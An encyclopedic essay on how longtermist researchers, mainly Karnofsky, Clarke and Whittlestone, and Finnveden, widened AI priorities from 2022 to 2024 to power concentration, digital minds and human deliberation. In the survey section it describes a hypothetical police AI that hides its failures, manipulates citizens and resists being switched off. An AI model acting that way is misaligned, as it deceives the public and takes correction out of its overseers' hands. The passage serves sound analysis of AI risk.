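# How longtermists widened their AI agenda beyond misalignment, 2022–2024

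## Longtermism and AI before 2022

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. It developed largely within effective altruism, a movement of philosophers, donors and researchers who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many longtermists concentrate on existential catastrophes, events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Over the 2000s and 2010s, a growing number came to see artificial intelligence as a leading potential cause of such a catastrophe. Most of their work on AI addressed the problem of making a very capable system try to do what people want. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers in and around the movement published lists of other problems that AI could raise even if that one were solved.

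That single problem is alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is the failure to achieve this. An aligned system need not be benevolent, since a system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by speeding up science and technology. Older writing more often uses the term superintelligence, meaning a machine mind that far surpasses human minds in general ability. Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or rulers become fixed for a very long time. Examples would be a regime that never lost power or a superintelligence with goals that nobody could change.

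Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the largest funder of longtermist AI work in these years. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for proven, inexpensive ways to help people in poor countries, such as malaria nets. According to Longterm Wiki's online profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he directed hundreds of millions of Open Philanthropy's dollars toward reducing existential risks from AI. One grant, which he discussed in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, gave $30 million to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

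### Why alignment came first

The case for putting alignment ahead of everything else starts from the concern that a failure would be irreversible. In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2014) compared humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans have the advantage of building the machine, but they would probably get only one attempt, because a superintelligence with unfriendly goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing those goals. If that attempt failed, any conclusions about sharing the profits of AI or granting rights to digital beings would hardly matter, because nobody could act on them.

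Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had reached the same view a decade earlier and put it more bluntly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) split the making of a "Friendly AI" into three tasks. The designer must keep the system's goals stable while it rewrites its own code, choose something good for it to do, and specify its goals without accidentally wiping out humanity. Yudkowsky thought the last was the hard part. In his example, an AI that learns to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until someone solved this problem, he argued, the designer's intentions would not affect the outcome, and he compared arguing about the ideal future to planning a victory party before the battle. He distrusted such arguments enough to make members of one mailing list donate $10 to his institute to speculate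 for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until superintelligence arrived.

The same reasoning made misuse a lower priority. When people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, Yudkowsky replied that they would fail just as well-intentioned researchers would, with the same result for everyone else, and that the well-intentioned researchers were far more likely to build one first. This answer holds only while nobody knows how to align a system. Once somebody does, the motives of whoever gives the instructions matter a great deal. Yudkowsky saw this and considered terrorists who had solved the technical problem, but he offered little more than the hope that people careful enough to solve it would also fear their own moral mistakes.

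### What an aligned superintelligence would take care of

Solving alignment also promised to greatly reduce other risks. Bostrom expected superintelligence to virtually eliminate risks from nature, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and to reduce accidents with new technologies because it would make fewer mistakes than people do. He expected it to end wars, technology races and other failures of coordination at least if it formed a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power with no rival. He discussed worlds in which many powers compete in a separate chapter.

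Bostrom argued from this that the order in which technologies arrive matters. If superintelligence comes before advanced nanotechnology, humanity faces only the risks of superintelligence, which can then keep the nanotechnology safe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. There could therefore be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology. But he noted that this argument assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and he saw strong reasons to think the danger would fall over several decades as people made progress on controlling such systems. In that case delay might be better, even though it would mean longer exposure to other risks.

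To decide which goals to give the machine, Yudkowsky proposed a scheme he called coherent extrapolated volition, which would consult humanity indirectly. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to correct for such mistakes across the whole species. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer, and had together become more like the people they wished to be. It would act on these wishes where they strongly agreed, and stop and do nothing where they were too chaotic to interpret.

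It was meant only as a starting point, or "initial dynamic". The process would find out what humanity wanted and then replace itself with that, which might be another AI, a legislative procedure or a constitution. The programmers would not have to decide whether chimpanzees deserve citizenship, one of his examples, because the process would settle it on the next round. Much of what appeared on the lists of 2022 to 2024 could be left to the process in the same way.

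Yudkowsky hedged the proposal heavily. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that he had confused the starting process with a description of a pleasant society to live in, and he warned that he might scrap the idea the following year. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists, among the idea's main problems, the possibility that human values do not converge. Yudkowsky worried that if only a fifth of people cared about kindness even after the correction, the rest might pass a rule that let anyone create innocent beings on their own computers and torture them. He considered this "a real possibility". As safeguards, he proposed an off switch and perhaps a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted result and could veto it before anyone set the system irrevocably in motion. He did not want the AI to run human affairs for good. He guessed that people would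 want "emergency first aid" from it, and then time to grow up.

Bostrom generalized the idea into the principle of epistemic deference, which holds that people should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible, because those beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics. He pointed out that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Writing present-day convictions permanently into a superintelligence would risk preserving errors as grave as the acceptance of slavery. He therefore saw delegating such judgments to the superintelligence as a protection against lock-in.

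Bostrom applied the same thought to choosing research topics. On his account, the value of a discovery is the value of having it sooner than it would otherwise have come. If a superintelligence will soon outperform every living philosopher, solving an old problem slightly earlier gains little, and thinkers could leave some of the eternal questions to "our hopefully more competent successors" while they work on making sure that such successors exist. He limited this to questions that can wait. People have to work out for themselves whatever they need before an intelligence explosion (a rapid leap from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence), and he thought this included more than engineering. He recommended searching for considerations that could overturn existing priorities, building a network of thoughtful donors, and establishing a norm that superintelligence should benefit all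 of humanity. Under one version of the norm, a "windfall clause", a firm would promise to share with everybody any annual profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars.

So neither writer claimed that alignment alone would be enough. Their hopes depended on builders choosing the right sort of goal and giving up the chance to keep control for themselves. Their hopes about war and racing also depended on the superintelligence having no rivals. Narrow alignment, meaning that a system does what its developers or users intend, secures none of these conditions. The debate over delegation from 2022 onwards concerns what narrow alignment leaves unsecured. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later contribution to that debate, concedes that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the remaining challenges but not all.

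### Wider lists before 2022

Some researchers had begun to catalogue the remaining problems well before then. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, published a research agenda for AI governance in 2018. It treated the arrival of advanced AI as a problem for politics and institutions as well as for engineers, and covered dangers such as lasting totalitarian rule and war between great powers. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on the philosophy of AI, compiled a list of the main sources of AI risk. He included both technical failures and dangers that come from the people in charge, such as the corruption of human values and locking in values too early.

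Michael Aird's "Crucial questions for longtermists", written for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2020, covered a wider range of topics. It collected questions that longtermists disagreed on or had overlooked, and whose answers might change their strategy. The list included biotechnology, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, but several entries closely anticipate the later agenda: whether people will create sentient digital beings, perhaps by accident; how long a global totalitarian regime could last, and whether police and military use of AI makes one more likely; and how to prepare for a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out its values before it takes irreversible steps. Aird did not answer or rank the questions, so the list gave donors topics to consider but no guidance on which to fund.

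Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave a more specific answer in 2021, when a reader asked him what research outside alignment would help AI go well. He wanted more careful futurism and better ways to monitor and enforce agreements about AI development. He worried that AI might advance physical technology faster than wisdom, that careless negotiators might use it to bind themselves to rash commitments, and that a flood of AI-driven arguments might disrupt people's collective thinking about what they want. He was also interested in how humans should treat AI systems, and in which kind of AI should inherit the world if people mean to hand it over. He admitted he had no detailed views on governance.

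### The "Most Important Century"

By then Open Philanthropy had its own reasons to write down the whole argument. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a hypothesis that nobody had written up in one place. The reasoning was spread across conversations, whiteboards and circulating drafts, where sceptics could not examine it. Colleagues wrote technical reports on the main parts, but these were dense, and it was hard to see how they fitted together. In 2021 Karnofsky connected them in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes.

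The argument has three steps. First, humanity could eventually build a civilisation that spans the galaxy, runs on computers and stays stable for a very long time. Second, this could happen far sooner than most people imagine, because growth accelerated over much of history and would accelerate again if machines took over invention. Karnofsky pictured a digital scientist or engineer able to do everything a person does to advance technology. Its owners could copy it and run it at high speed, and progress that might otherwise take 100,000 years could take ten years, or one. He called this PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"). Third, AI could provide such a system this century. In a September 2021 post on Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and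 about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky answered the objection that all this sounds too strange by arguing that the present is already strange. He told 80,000 Hours that it is almost impossible to imagine today's rate of economic growth lasting more than about another 8,200 years, a very short time compared with the age of the galaxy. If growth is now slowing for good, people alive today have seen the tail end of the fastest growth there will ever be. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the whole picture as absurd, but it does little to support the predicted dates, which rest on forecasting methods that Karnofsky himself called very far from perfect.

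He thought more than survival was at stake. The years around the arrival of such AI would also determine the new civilisation's values and who was in charge of its various parts. Many of its members might be digital people, detailed computer simulations of persons, and he thought they would probably matter morally as other people do. Carl Shulman and Bostrom were writing about digital minds at about the same time.

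It was harder to say what to do about it, and Karnofsky offered two frames for the question. In the "caution" frame, the danger lies in developing PASTA too quickly or recklessly. He ranked misaligned AI as the worst way the transition might go. The next worst was "adversarial technological maturity", in which AI systems serve their owners and rival countries or coalitions race to copy themselves and expand through space before the others can. The fastest and least careful might soon outnumber everyone else, war might break out, and one person or regime could end up in permanent control of large parts of the galaxy. It would be better if countries negotiated beforehand, perhaps by allowing each a certain number of digital people in a certain region of space. The best outcome would be for countries to coordinate well enough to put off every irreversible step and leave time for a long reflection,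 an idea he took from the philosopher Toby Ord.

The second-worst outcome in this ranking requires no misaligned AI. Bostrom had relied on a superintelligence without rivals to end war and racing. Karnofsky instead imagined several groups with obedient AI, each afraid of what the others might do with theirs. He allowed in a footnote that some versions could be worse than misalignment, for instance if people who deliberately inflict suffering gained power.

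The "competition" frame focuses on who develops PASTA first. If one country does so before the rest, its government will make many of the crucial decisions about the technologies that follow, and the leading companies will also have a large say. People who think in these terms may want to speed up AI work in less authoritarian countries, or to back laboratories whose leaders seem wise. Under the "caution" frame, these actions seem likely to fuel a race, and it is better to discourage investment and build trust between the major powers. The two frames can overlap, since someone might favour haste now to give one country enough of a lead to slow down later. Karnofsky put serious weight on both but feared that people would favour competition by default, because they like the idea of helping the good guys win, they are too sure they know who the good guys are, and speeding up AI is lucrative.

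Specialists disagreed widely about how hard alignment is. Cold Takes cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others saw more than a 95% chance. The survey can't establish who is right, but such wide disagreement makes it hard to justify planning only for the case in which alignment fails.

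Solving alignment would also not have told anyone what specific steps a government or company should take once it could accelerate science dramatically, a question Karnofsky left open. For the time being, he recommended technical alignment research, work on the strategic questions, efforts to give governments and societies better values, and a larger community of people who took the whole picture seriously. He had less to suggest to donors. Karnofsky, who co-led the field's largest funder, wrote that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let anyone stop worrying about alignment or digital dystopias, because too few people were paying attention and nobody had a clear enough idea of what to do.

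## The lists of 2022 and early 2023

Karnofsky (2022) soon made the lack of clear ideas the subject of a research agenda. On 24 February he posted *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He chose eleven questions that would be useful to people with decisions to make. A question qualified if a well-argued best guess at the answer would let people do much more, which often meant letting donors spend much more.

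For each question he described what an answer would change, how he would start looking for one, and who was already trying. For most of the questions he knew of fewer than ten people working on an answer, and for a couple he knew of nobody. He estimated that fewer than 20 people in total worked full-time on questions like these at organisations with more than one member. That estimate is one well-placed person's impression, and it leaves out much related work because he counted only direct attempts at the big questions. Someone writing a narrow historical case study would probably not have been counted.

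That same month, 80,000 Hours added a note to *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*, recommending Karnofsky's list of questions as particularly high-impact and warning that many of them did not fit into any one discipline.

### Eleven questions for donors

Four of the questions are about alignment, though none is about finding a new method of achieving it. Karnofsky wanted to know how hard alignment is, which experiments would change people's minds about its difficulty, which research tasks newcomers could usefully take on, and what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. He could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would convince him an AI system was safe. A great deal of spending would depend on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, donors should pay for efforts to persuade governments and companies to coordinate. If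 it is fairly easy, they could instead help the countries or companies most likely to use powerful AI wisely to develop it first.

Four more questions come under the heading of AI strategy. One is how to compare possible long-run futures: a near-utopia, a world close to the worst possible, a world run by misaligned AI, and middling worlds, such as one under a global government whose leaders never think hard about what is worth doing. People need this comparison to choose between caution and competition, because steps that reduce the chance of misaligned AI can raise the chance that the wrong people control obedient AI.

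Karnofsky also wanted to compare nearer events, such as one country rather than another developing transformative AI first, or the technology arriving five years later. His Open Philanthropy colleagues Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith had led work on a rough spreadsheet that modelled each country's odds of gaining a decisive lead and the outcomes that might follow. He said that small modelling choices might change the results a lot, and that people would be right to mock Open Philanthropy if it relied on the spreadsheet, as it stood, for high-stakes decisions.

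The remaining three questions concern "takeoff", the transition from AI of modest importance to AI that remakes the world. Karnofsky sketched three versions, lasting weeks, lasting five to ten years, and giving well over a decade of clear warning. Improving institutions generally makes sense with a decade of warning, but if takeoff lasts only weeks, nearly everything depends on what a few laboratories and governments have already prepared. He also asked which narrow uses of AI might change the world before AI becomes good at everything. For example, if armies and police forces came to rely on robots, anyone who gained control of the robots could attempt a coup. The last question was how longtermist donors should invest. He estimated that an extra percentage point of return each year could easily bring them more than $1 billion over a decade, and he noted that their money was disproportionately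 exposed to cryptocurrency.

### If alignment were solved and everyone meant well

In one of the strategy questions, Karnofsky asked what a "realistic best case transition to transformative AI" would look like. He assumed 99th-percentile luck in two respects: alignment turns out to be straightforward and takes few resources, and the people at the leading AI companies, along with many senior advisers in the relevant governments, care most about what is best for the world. Even then, he found it daunting to picture, step by step, how the world would reach a great outcome.

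The problems start with fairly ordinary decisions, such as letting companies sell aligned AI like any other commercial service. He did not know whether this would turn out well, or what rules would help if it did not. If anyone may create unlimited digital people and each of them can vote, whoever makes the most copies will win elections. A government could restrict copying or voting, but even one with good intentions would not necessarily know which to choose. A long reflection might need some global authority to stop countries from racing to settle the galaxy in the meantime, and he could not say how such an authority should come about.

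People who mean well can also undermine one another's plans. Karnofsky gave the example of someone who intends to use transformative AI to set up a world government by force, trusting only their own judgment. If several leaders think this way, each has a reason to race the others. He therefore wanted a plan that its supporters could announce publicly, so that rivals would be fairly likely to cooperate if they expected each other to follow it. He thought wide agreement on such a plan would be worth billions of dollars of longtermist money.

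Karnofsky suggested starting with crude stories. In one, a free market in AI works out well because people use AI to become enlightened. In another, members of the United Nations agree on rules in advance and keep to them. The researcher would ask why nearly all the stories seemed so bad to rely on, and revise them until one no longer seemed too absurd to tell someone else. Karnofsky said that simply asking the AI what to do might be enough, but he advised against counting on it.

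Karnofsky could not picture a good path, but this does not show that none exists. Societies have seldom had a plan for a great change before they lived through it, and nobody drew up a realistic best case for the industrial revolution. Karnofsky had some sympathy with this objection. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that he would be tempted to work on other problems if people could adapt to AI as it came, and that much of the case for planning depends on things moving far faster than anyone expects. The missing plan should therefore worry someone who expects the transition to take two years much more than someone who expects it to take fifty.

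Karnofsky also considered a harder case, in which alignment is still unsolved. A company is more than 95% sure that three months of work would give it an AI able to automate science. It would need at least another year to be confident of aligning the system, and it has little idea how close its rivals are. He knew of no plausible general proposal for what a company near transformative AI should do. Thinking through such cases had given him a simple flowchart and one practical lesson, that keeping thieves from copying a trained system is very hard and very important in many situations.

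In the same post, Karnofsky discouraged talented people from looking for an entirely new cause more important than AI. As far as he could tell, longtermists had found no strong new candidate in over a decade. If one exists, he argued, a wiser and more powerful civilisation that had avoided misaligned AI would be better placed to deal with it. This is a good reason to avoid the catastrophe first, but the argument has a gap, which is the subject of his own best-case question. He could not say how a world with aligned AI would become that wiser civilisation.

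### The overview of early 2023

About a year later, in early 2023, Karnofsky listed the problems themselves. Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, which followed several posts on misaligned AI, goes through six issues in plain language. He summed up the situation as "we're not ready for this" and warned readers that they would find the discussion very unsatisfying.

Karnofsky wanted the list to cover issues where the future could look durably and dramatically different depending on how people handle the arrival of transformative AI, and where doing the right things beforehand could make a big, lasting difference. A cure for a disease that arrives forty years early would not qualify on those grounds alone. He started from an argument for making no special preparations, which holds that AI may mainly speed up science and bring humanity the same future sooner, so people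 can work towards a better world in the usual ways and deal with problems as they come up. He disagreed, but he took from the argument a warning against listing everything that might happen as technology advances.

Karnofsky put misaligned AI first on his list because the other issues seemed irrelevant if AI systems with their own aims defeated humanity. He called the next issue "power imbalances". AI might pack hundreds of years of technical progress into a few months, so a country with a few months' lead would in effect be centuries ahead of the rest. He compared this to the time when a few smallish European states took over much of the world. He again suggested that rivals might agree in advance to share resources, but he did not know what such a deal would look like or whether it could be enforced. Under the same heading he mentioned the opposite danger, that powerful technology spreads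 too widely and too fast. He cited Bostrom's hypothetical example of home biology tools that let anyone with basic training kill millions.

Other entries on the Cold Takes list concern early choices that might have lasting effects. AI may become a powerful tool of persuasion before it becomes great at science, and people could try to make education and truth-seeking its main early uses instead. Under "new life forms", Karnofsky asked which AI systems and digital people should have rights, whether the law should forbid creating minds that will predictably suffer a lot, and whether anyone should be free to create minds that always support a particular party. Somebody who made billions of self-copying minds to promote one ideology could change the future drastically. Under "persistent policies and norms", he suggested that ethics may change more slowly than technology. A society that cares little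 for animals might then go through explosive growth and still treat them just as badly.

His last entry is the speed of development. If human society is unlikely to adapt well to very rapid change, slowing that change might ease all the other problems on his list. Each company and government has an incentive to hurry, so they would have to slow down together, through agreements or regulation.

Not every entry clearly passes the test. Karnofsky offered a universal basic income, introduced before AI causes lasting mass unemployment, as an example of a policy worth settling early. But he doubted that unemployment would be such a big issue, and he could not see why governments would find it easier to act before the problem appeared than after. Rules on votes for copied minds are a stronger case, because once the copies exist and can vote, they can block any later attempt to take the vote away.

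### Why misalignment stayed first

After describing all six issues, Karnofsky said he was still most focused on misalignment. He thought it was likely unless people took specific steps to prevent it, and that the odds of avoiding it would improve as more people understood the danger. These are reasons to work on alignment, but they do not explain why the other issues should get less attention, which he justified by citing two doubts.

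He doubted that anyone could name goals in the other areas that would hold up in a radically different world. He could not say with confidence which digital entities should have rights, or which uses of AI he hoped would come first. He felt most confident in two very broad ideas: that it is bad if AI systems defeat humanity to pursue their own goals, and that it is good if good decision-makers make the key decisions.

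This is a strong reason not to have written detailed rules on digital minds into law in 2023. It is a weaker reason for ranking alignment above everything else, because it rests on comparing a broad goal for alignment with detailed goals for the other areas. Those areas have broad goals too, such as preventing one cruel person from ruling everybody forever, or preventing the creation of billions of minds that suffer. Karnofsky raised both kinds of danger in the same post. He lacked a way to turn such goals into useful action, but that step is also difficult in alignment, where he had struggled a year earlier to say what evidence would show that a system was safe. Not knowing the right policy is also a reason to fund research into it, as he in effect proposed in his 2022 list, or to put off irreversible decisions until people know more.

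Karnofsky also doubted that people could identify good decision-makers to put in charge, because he thought present behaviour mostly does not reveal what someone would do with enormous power. In Cold Takes, he described having seen company A say that it must build transformative AI before company B in order to help the world, while company B said the same about company A. He proposed caution as one possible test, meaning a willingness to risk losing the lead in order to reduce everyone's risk from misaligned AI. He compared this with the judgment of Solomon, in which the true mother gives up her baby rather than let the king cut it in two.

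Countries seemed easier to judge, since he thought it fairly clear that non-authoritarian ones would be better. But he was nervous about urging American officials to win a race, because they might set up a national project that paid little attention to safety. Other governments might then start their own, and might find it easier than the United States to raise huge sums of public money quickly.

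Karnofsky had a personal reason to be careful about such judgments. Wiblin and Harris note that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company, which gives him a conflict of interest over which companies deserve trust. His distrust of such judgments seems well founded, but it is only a reason not to try to pick a winner. Limits on what any leader may do with AI, such as his own idea of a deal to share resources, do not depend on knowing who the good people are, and they are more useful the less anyone knows about that. He treated power imbalances mainly as a matter of getting the right people into the lead, which may have made the whole issue look less promising than it was.

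The caution test also has a weakness, because a would-be dictator could pass it. He too wants the world to survive, so he might take great care to avoid misalignment and still be a terrible person to trust with power.

The ranking also rested on a tentative optimism. In an appendix to the overview, Karnofsky guessed that if humanity avoids catastrophe, the average quality of life will probably end up higher than today. Human life has improved over the last couple of hundred years of growth, and advanced technology might make good lives so cheap to provide that even a selfish ruler would allow them. Someone who believes this can concentrate on preventing disaster and expect the rest to go reasonably well.

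He was far from confident in the guess and also gave reasons to worry. One person or a small group might end up ruling the world. Ruthless competition might favour organisations that leave no room for leisure, love or art. In any case, the guess cannot justify neglecting the other issues, because he assumed humanity had already got through them without catastrophe, and he ignored the special role AI might play.

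By July 2023 he was putting more weight on what could go wrong after alignment. He told Wiblin and Harris that alignment was still "the number one thing", but that a world of very capable AI systems doing exactly what humans want would be "very scary", and that he would still work on AI full-time if he knew such a world was coming. He saw no reason to think that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming rich or powerful, so he was evidently not relying on selfish rulers to provide a utopia, even one that would take few of their resources. He thought alignment was the first thing to work on, but also that many of the other issues were getting too little attention.

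### A catalogue from the academic literature

Two Cambridge researchers, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), had meanwhile reviewed papers on AI's effects on society for *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. They listed the effects that might still matter in the far future, which they took to begin perhaps 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy an AI technology. An effect qualified if it could change the odds of a global catastrophe or human extinction, lock in important features of the world, or make the world persistently better or worse in some other way, as ending all disease would.

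Clarke and Whittlestone did not treat faster progress alone as a separate kind of lasting effect, because they found the arguments for it less certain. Karnofsky had a similar reason for not listing everything that AI might bring sooner. But he wanted to know what to work on, whereas Clarke and Whittlestone covered both benefits and harms without ranking them.

They sorted the effects into five areas: science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how well people and institutions form true and considered beliefs) and values. Alignment comes under values, because it will help decide whether humanity keeps any say over its future. Their example of misalignment is a police AI system that has learned to reduce reported crime. At first policing seems to improve, so the authorities come to depend on the system and invest less in training people to do the work. As the system grows more capable, it keeps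 reported crime down by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. It may then resist being switched off, because reported crime would rise again. A system that reduced actual crime would avoid this failure, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a crime, and an obedient system would enforce that definition even if a tyrant chose it.

Clarke and Whittlestone also described how the future could lose its value without any AI system taking control. People and nations already give up things they care about to compete, as when workers sacrifice time with their families or states buy weapons with money that could have gone to schools. Biological people need some minimum of wellbeing to keep competing, but digital people might not. Under enough pressure, digital people might edit their own preferences to become ever more productive, until their lives contained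 little that anyone values.

The two researchers were pessimistic about most of the areas. They saw more investment going into AI that makes conflict more likely than into AI that helps people cooperate, and they saw more reason to expect AI to damage public reasoning than to improve it. They thought greater concentration of power was a real possibility on current trends, though they found little analysis of its long-term effects. They could not tell whether faster science would do lasting good or harm.

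Much of the evidence for these verdicts came from AI already in use, such as the recommendation algorithms of social media companies. The survey offers plausible stories rather than measurements for most of the steps between polarisation on a video site and an effect that lasts a century. A survey of this kind can also easily miss what nobody has written about yet. Clarke and Whittlestone acknowledged this limitation when discussing ways AI could permanently reduce inequality, and they asked for more work on the possible benefits.

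| Problem | Karnofsky, February 2022 | Cold Takes, early 2023 | Clarke and Whittlestone, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Four of eleven questions | First priority | Under values |
| Concentrated power | Through questions on who leads, and coups | Own entry | Own area |
| Dangerous technology in many hands | Only through theft of AI systems | Under power imbalances | Under science |
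| War and cooperation | Through rivalry and agreements | Through deals between rivals | Own area |
| Digital minds | An example in the best-case question | Own entry | Under science and values |
| Persuasion and public reasoning | An example of early uses | Under early applications | Own area |
| Speed of change | Through takeoff | Own entry | Under science |
| Lasting policies and norms | Absent | Own entry | Through lock-in |
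| Settling space | An example in the best-case question | Only as background | Absent |

The lists overlap considerably, but they were not independent. Clarke and Whittlestone cited Karnofsky's earlier writing on Cold Takes, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Dafoe's research agenda, and they thanked Michael Aird, who had compiled the "Crucial questions" of 2020, for his comments. People who read one another's work had come to share a set of worries, so their agreement adds only a little to the case for any one of them.

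The lists differ most on war. Karnofsky wrote about races and deals that might prevent them, but Clarke and Whittlestone looked at how fighting might begin. An automated border patrol could open fire by mistake, or a prediction system could give a false warning of an imminent attack. AI might also help one nuclear power find and destroy another's hidden launch sites, which would give both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis. Better alignment might prevent the accidents at the border, but it would not reduce the nuclear risk, because in that case the AI would be doing what its owners want.

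## The project lists of late 2023 and 2024

Karnofsky had written mainly for donors and researchers. During 2023 the same concerns reached the people who recruit for effective altruism, who had to decide how much effort to put into AI safety. Some of them met in late September at the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only event in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (Thomson, MaxDalton and michel, 2023) described the goal as helping key people make better plans for the next two years. According to *Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, a survey of 41 people before the event covered how to divide resources and how the movement should relate to AI safety.

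The organisers also wanted a memo on topics other than alignment that might become more important as AI advanced. It would help them judge how far community-building resources should go to AI safety alone, and how far to a broader pool of people. Lukas Finnveden, who worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote in his own name, supplied the memo and published a lightly edited version on 11 November. Finnveden (2023), in *Memo on some neglected topics*, offered five examples:

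- the moral value of AI systems;
- making AI behave cooperatively towards humans, other AI systems and other civilisations, whether or not it is aligned;
- how governments and other institutions could keep up with explosive growth, meaning economic and technological progress many times faster than today's;
- ways AI could derail human deliberation, for instance through very powerful persuasion;
- positive visions of how society could come to make wise and kind decisions about its resources.

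Most of this was familiar from Karnofsky's lists. The second topic was newer, because it covers worlds in which alignment has failed.

Finnveden did not recommend a percentage split. He thought that ethics, philosophy and skill at setting priorities mattered more for these topics than for alignment, where people with different moral views often agree on what is important. People who care about the far future may worry most about deliberation going permanently wrong, while others may care more about how soon AI solves today's problems. This is a reason to recruit more broadly, although he did not want recruiters to push utilitarianism or any other single ethical theory.

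It also counts against recruiting only technical safety researchers, but he thought that would have been a mistake anyway, since governance and forecasting are valuable even to someone who cares only about alignment. He expected recruiters to talk about much the same things in either case, because people working on alignment need a basic sense of how AI might speed up innovation and change society, and people working on the other topics need to understand alignment. He was unsure whether to build a community around effective altruism or around the prospect of transformative AI. If explosive growth is close, someone who understands that well but lacks some of the movement's other virtues might contribute more than a committed effective altruist who doesn't understand it. Anyone able to work on the neglected topics should probably do so, unless they have a stronger comparative advantage in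 something like alignment.

### Comparing the topics with alignment

Finnveden then compared the topics with alignment on importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little work people are doing) and tractability (how much extra work would help). He judged the topics about as important as alignment and, counting only past work, more neglected. He thought their tractability was very unclear, but probably lower.

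He worked through one case, the possibility that human deliberation goes badly without misalignment or any other obvious catastrophe. He thought it was easy to defend an estimate that 10% of the future's value was at stake, and reasonable to go significantly higher. Effective altruists had done fewer than ten full-time years of work on the problem in the context of very fast technological progress, and he knew of no very relevant work outside the movement. He offered only a rule of thumb for tractability, that most problems are within a factor of about 100 of each other.

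A rough calculation shows how much depends on that last factor. Suppose that each doubling of the work done on a problem solves the same fraction of it, so that every added year achieves less than the one before. The value of one more year is then

I × T × log₂((W + 1) / W)

where I is the share of the future's value at stake, T is the fraction of the problem that each doubling solves, and W is the number of years of work already done.

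The 10% and the ten years are Finnveden's figures, and ten years was his upper limit. The other inputs below are illustrative. They give alignment 1,000 years of past work, 1% of the problem solved by each doubling, and the same 10% stake, in line with his view that its importance is comparable.

| Problem | Years already worked | Solved per doubling | Value of one more year (millionths of the future's value) |
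|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (illustrative) | 1,000 | 1% | 1.44 |
| Deliberation, equally tractable (illustrative) | 10 | 1% | 137.50 |
| Deliberation, 10 times less tractable (illustrative) | 10 | 0.1% | 13.75 |
| Deliberation, 100 times less tractable (illustrative) | 10 | 0.01% | 1.38 |

If the two problems are equally tractable, a year spent on deliberation is worth about 95 times as much as a year spent on alignment. If alignment is 100 times more tractable, a year spent on it is worth slightly more. If alignment has had only 300 years of work, again an illustrative number, being 29 times more tractable is enough to put it ahead.

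The full gap would require alignment to be near the top of the usual range and deliberation near the bottom. Nobody knows whether that is so, and the uncertainty is a reason to do some work on deliberation. Suppose, for illustration, a one-in-ten chance that the problems are equally tractable and a nine-in-ten chance that deliberation is 100 times harder. The average value of another year on deliberation is then about 15 millionths, ten times the figure for alignment, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely case. Finnveden similarly argued that, because so few people had tried, most of the value of more work would probably come from finding out whether it could succeed.

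Diminishing returns also limit how many people this argument can justify. In the middle case, where deliberation is ten times less tractable, its advantage disappears once the total reaches about 100 years of work. That would support a small field, which could grow if the first results were good. The assumption about doublings is least reliable when a field is new, since the first few years of work might solve easy problems or produce nothing usable.

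How much past work one counts may matter even more than tractability. Finnveden admitted that neglectedness depends on what one counts. Political scientists, psychologists and historians have studied propaganda and public debate for generations. If 1,000 years of their work applied to a world of very fast progress, deliberation would lose its whole advantage in the illustration, even with equal tractability.

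Work that AI may do later raises the same difficulty. Finnveden observed in a footnote that one could count it as lower importance, lower neglectedness or lower tractability. If AI later contributes the equivalent of an illustrative 10,000 years of work on the problem of deliberation, the value of an extra human year today falls to about 0.14 millionths, well below the value for alignment. The same correction should lower the value for alignment by less, because people have to do much of that work before they can trust AI to help. The correction also treats early and late work as interchangeable, which they may not be. Finnveden thought the delegation argument, that these problems can wait because aligned AI will help solve them, was pretty good but not decisive.

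### From topics to projects

One reader of the memo, fairly early in their career, was interested in spending three months on such questions but feared that nothing they wrote would change anything. Finnveden replied that he hoped to publish some more concrete projects soon. Another commenter thought ordinary venture capital could pay for some of the work, since investors would not need to share the movement's beliefs about AI.

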